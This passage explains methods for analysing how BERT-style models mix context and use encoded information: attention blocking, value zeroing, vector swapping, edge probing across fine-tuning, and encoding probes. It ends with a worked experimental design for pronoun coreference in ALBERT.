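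To find how information from the noun reaches the masked verb, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention over ranges of layers. Preventing the verb from attending to the noun lowered accuracy by only about 10%. Preventing every token from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40%, and blocking attention in layers 2 to 8 had the largest effect. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words. In an edge probing task, one span's vector might likewise receive information about the other span through a third word.

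### How much each token draws on the others

Context-mixing measures estimate how far a token's new vector depends on each of the other tokens in a layer. Attention weights seem an obvious choice, but they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply and everything the layer does afterwards. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes value zeroing instead. In a layer's attention step, token i receives the sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is an attention weight and vⱼ is the transformed vector, or value, of token j. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) sets vⱼ to zero, keeps all the weights as they were, and runs the rest of the layer. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original one:

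Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(yᵢ without j, yᵢ)

A score of 0 means removing token j's contribution did not change the direction of token i's vector. For edge probing, a researcher could add up the scores of all tokens outside a span.

The paper tested value zeroing on BERT with sentences in which one word determines the form of another, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with "do" masked. The score for the deciding word ("pictures" here) was higher in layers where a probe could more easily read grammatical number at the masked position, with a rank correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.10 for attention weights. A tougher test compared the scores, combined over all layers, with how much BERT's confidence in the correct form fell when each word was blanked out. Value zeroing had the highest correlation of the methods compared, but it was only 0.26, or 0.31 after fine-tuning.

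Value zeroing measures how much a vector changes but doesn't identify the kind of information that enters it. "Pictures" could contribute its topic, its number or both, and the score would not distinguish these cases. Combining scores over layers also only approximates the indirect routes that Lasri and colleagues found to be important.

Measures of this kind can disagree about how much mixing takes place at all. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compares the length of what a token receives from others with the length of what it keeps from itself:

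mixing ratio = ‖from other tokens‖ / (‖from other tokens‖ + ‖from itself‖)

In masked language models this ratio was well below 0.5. A low ratio in layer 8, for example, shows only that layer 8 itself adds little context. The vector may still contain a lot of context because, as *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out, what a token keeps from itself already includes context from earlier layers.

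### Swapping vectors between two sentences

Swapping can test both whether information moves and whether the model relies on it. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, used sentence pairs such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence ending in "available". The last word determines whether "he" refers to Paul or George. They masked the pronoun and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two names in its place.

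For one token at one layer, they replaced its vector in the first sentence with its vector from the second, then let the model finish. Suppose the model gives Paul a probability of 0.6 and George 0.2 in the first sentence, so the odds are 3 to 1. If the swap changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.4, the odds fall to 0.5. The effect is the logarithm of their ratio:

effect = log(3 / 0.5) ≈ 1.8

The sentences differ in only one word, so any difference between their vectors for "Paul" must come from that word. If swapping those vectors changes the answer, the model also uses the difference.

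Yamakoshi and colleagues built 200 sentence pairs and focused on the largest ALBERT model, a relative of BERT, which got both sentences right in 31.5% of the pairs. The layer-by-layer results come from 58 pairs. Swapping the deciding word had a large effect in the early layers, but the effect began to fade around layer 9. Significant effects appeared at the masked pronoun from layer 6, at the remaining words from layer 7 and at the two names from layer 9. Swaps between sentences ending in synonyms ("accessible" and "available") had no significant effect.

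The route was different when grammar alone determined the answer, as in "They tried to call George but", followed by the masked pronoun and "weren't" or "wasn't". In these sentences, the effect was strongest at the masked pronoun from about layer 7.

Swapping one position at a time can miss information that the model keeps in several places, because the remaining copies preserve the answer. If several parts work jointly, the method treats each as contributing separately. A whole vector also contains more than the answer to "who is he?", so the swap might transfer a trace of "successful" that later layers still have to interpret. The swap therefore cannot show that the model had resolved the pronoun at that point.

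### Edge probes before and after fine-tuning

If edge probing scores measured what a model uses, we might expect training it for a new task to change them considerably. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, ran the edge probing suite on the 12-layer BERT before and after fine-tuning it on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference), finding answers in a passage, and dependency parsing. The last three columns give the change in F1.

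| Edge probing task | Before | Inference | Finding answers | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Constituents | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Dependencies | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Entities | 96.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Proto-roles | 84.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
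| Relations | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Most of the changes are small compared with the contextual gains, which range from 5.8 points on coreference to 24.1 on constituents. Repeated fine-tuning runs alone differed by about 0.7 points. BERT evidently retained the linguistic information, even though earlier studies found that models fine-tuned for inference often rely on shortcuts such as the number of words two sentences share. Merchant and colleagues suggest that the information remains available but does not always contribute to the final answer.

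We would also expect stable scores if fine-tuning changed only part of the network. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning on inference and on finding answers mostly changed the top layers. A probe that mixes layers can still read the almost unchanged lower ones, so its score could stay high even if the top layers had lost the label information. Fine-tuning on parsing changed BERT from layer 4 or 5 upwards and produced the largest gain in the table, on constituents.

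### Rebuilding the vectors from known features

A probe's score gives no indication of how much of the vector a label accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction with what they call an encoding probe. It receives known features of a word and tries to reconstruct the model's vector by linear regression. The measure of error is the share of variance left unexplained, and the contribution of a group of features is the increase in this share when the researchers leave the group out:

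contribution = unexplained(all other features) − unexplained(all features)

This measures different properties on the same scale and accounts for overlap between them. If part of speech only repeated what the word's identity already implies, leaving it out would make no difference.

For BERT, the features were static word embeddings and a syntactic group that included part of speech, dependency label and depth in the grammatical tree. Leaving out either one raised the error, and leaving out the word embeddings raised it more. BERT's vectors therefore contain information that the syntactic group captures and static embeddings do not. This information may not all be syntactic, because the group also includes the word's position in the sentence, which BERT receives as part of its input.

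The clearest contrast with ordinary probing came from a speech model that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds well above chance, but phonetic features explained almost none of the variance in the vectors. A probe can therefore recover a label even when the related features account for very little of the variation in the vectors.

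The model may still use a property that explains only a small share of the variance, since later layers could depend on a small but consistent difference. Shen and colleagues call their method observational for this reason. A feature's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it. For another speech model, compressing the word embeddings from 100 dimensions to 25 cut their measured contribution to 57% of its original value, so comparisons between large and small groups of features can be misleading.

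### A worked design for one coreference question

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether ALBERT's vectors encode who "he" refers to in the sentences about Paul and George, and whether the model uses that information. All the tests below would run on the same input, with the pronoun masked, because Elazar and colleagues found that masking a word can change the results considerably.

The edge probe takes two spans, "Paul" and the masked pronoun. The correct label is "true" when the sentence ends in "successful" and "false" when it ends in "available". The researcher trains a linear probe for each layer on many other pairs. No word that decides the label should appear in both the training and the test data, or the probe could learn to associate a trace of "successful" with the first name.

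As a control, the same probe is run on context-free embeddings. Its input is identical for both sentences, so it must give them the same answer and be right exactly half the time. A higher score would mean there is a mistake in the set-up. On contextual vectors, accuracy reliably above 50% shows that information from the last word has reached at least one of the spans. Synonym pairs provide a further check, since replacing "available" with "accessible" doesn't change the label and so shouldn't change the probe's answer.

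At each layer, the researcher swaps the vectors for "Paul" between the two sentences, then those for the masked pronoun, then both, and measures how each swap changes the odds of the two names. The researcher puts pairs that ALBERT gets wrong in a separate group. If the probe is often right on those pairs, the label is readable from the vectors but ALBERT is not using it properly.

The probe and the joint swap can agree or disagree at a given layer:

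| Probe | Joint swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At chance | No effect | The information has not arrived, or is there in a form that neither test detects |
| Above chance | No effect | The information has arrived, but ALBERT does not need this copy |
| At chance | Answer changes | ALBERT uses information that the probe cannot read |
| Above chance | Answer changes | The information has arrived and ALBERT uses at least some of it |

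Even in the last case, the probe may have read one thing while ALBERT used another, as with the mixed probe for grammatical number. A narrower swap can test this by exchanging only the part of the vector that the probe reads. If θ holds the probe's weights for one span, and h_A and h_B are that span's vectors in the two sentences, the new vector is

h_A′ = h_A + [θ · (h_B − h_A) / ‖θ‖²] θ

The probe now gives this span the same score as in the other sentence, while everything at right angles to θ stays the same. If the odds move towards George, and a change of equal length in a random direction has no such effect, ALBERT is using the direction that the probe found. To find the layers at which the information arrived, the researcher can block attention to the last word over different ranges of layers, both from all tokens and from the two spans alone.

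A left-to-right model would need different sentences, with the deciding word before at least one of the spans.
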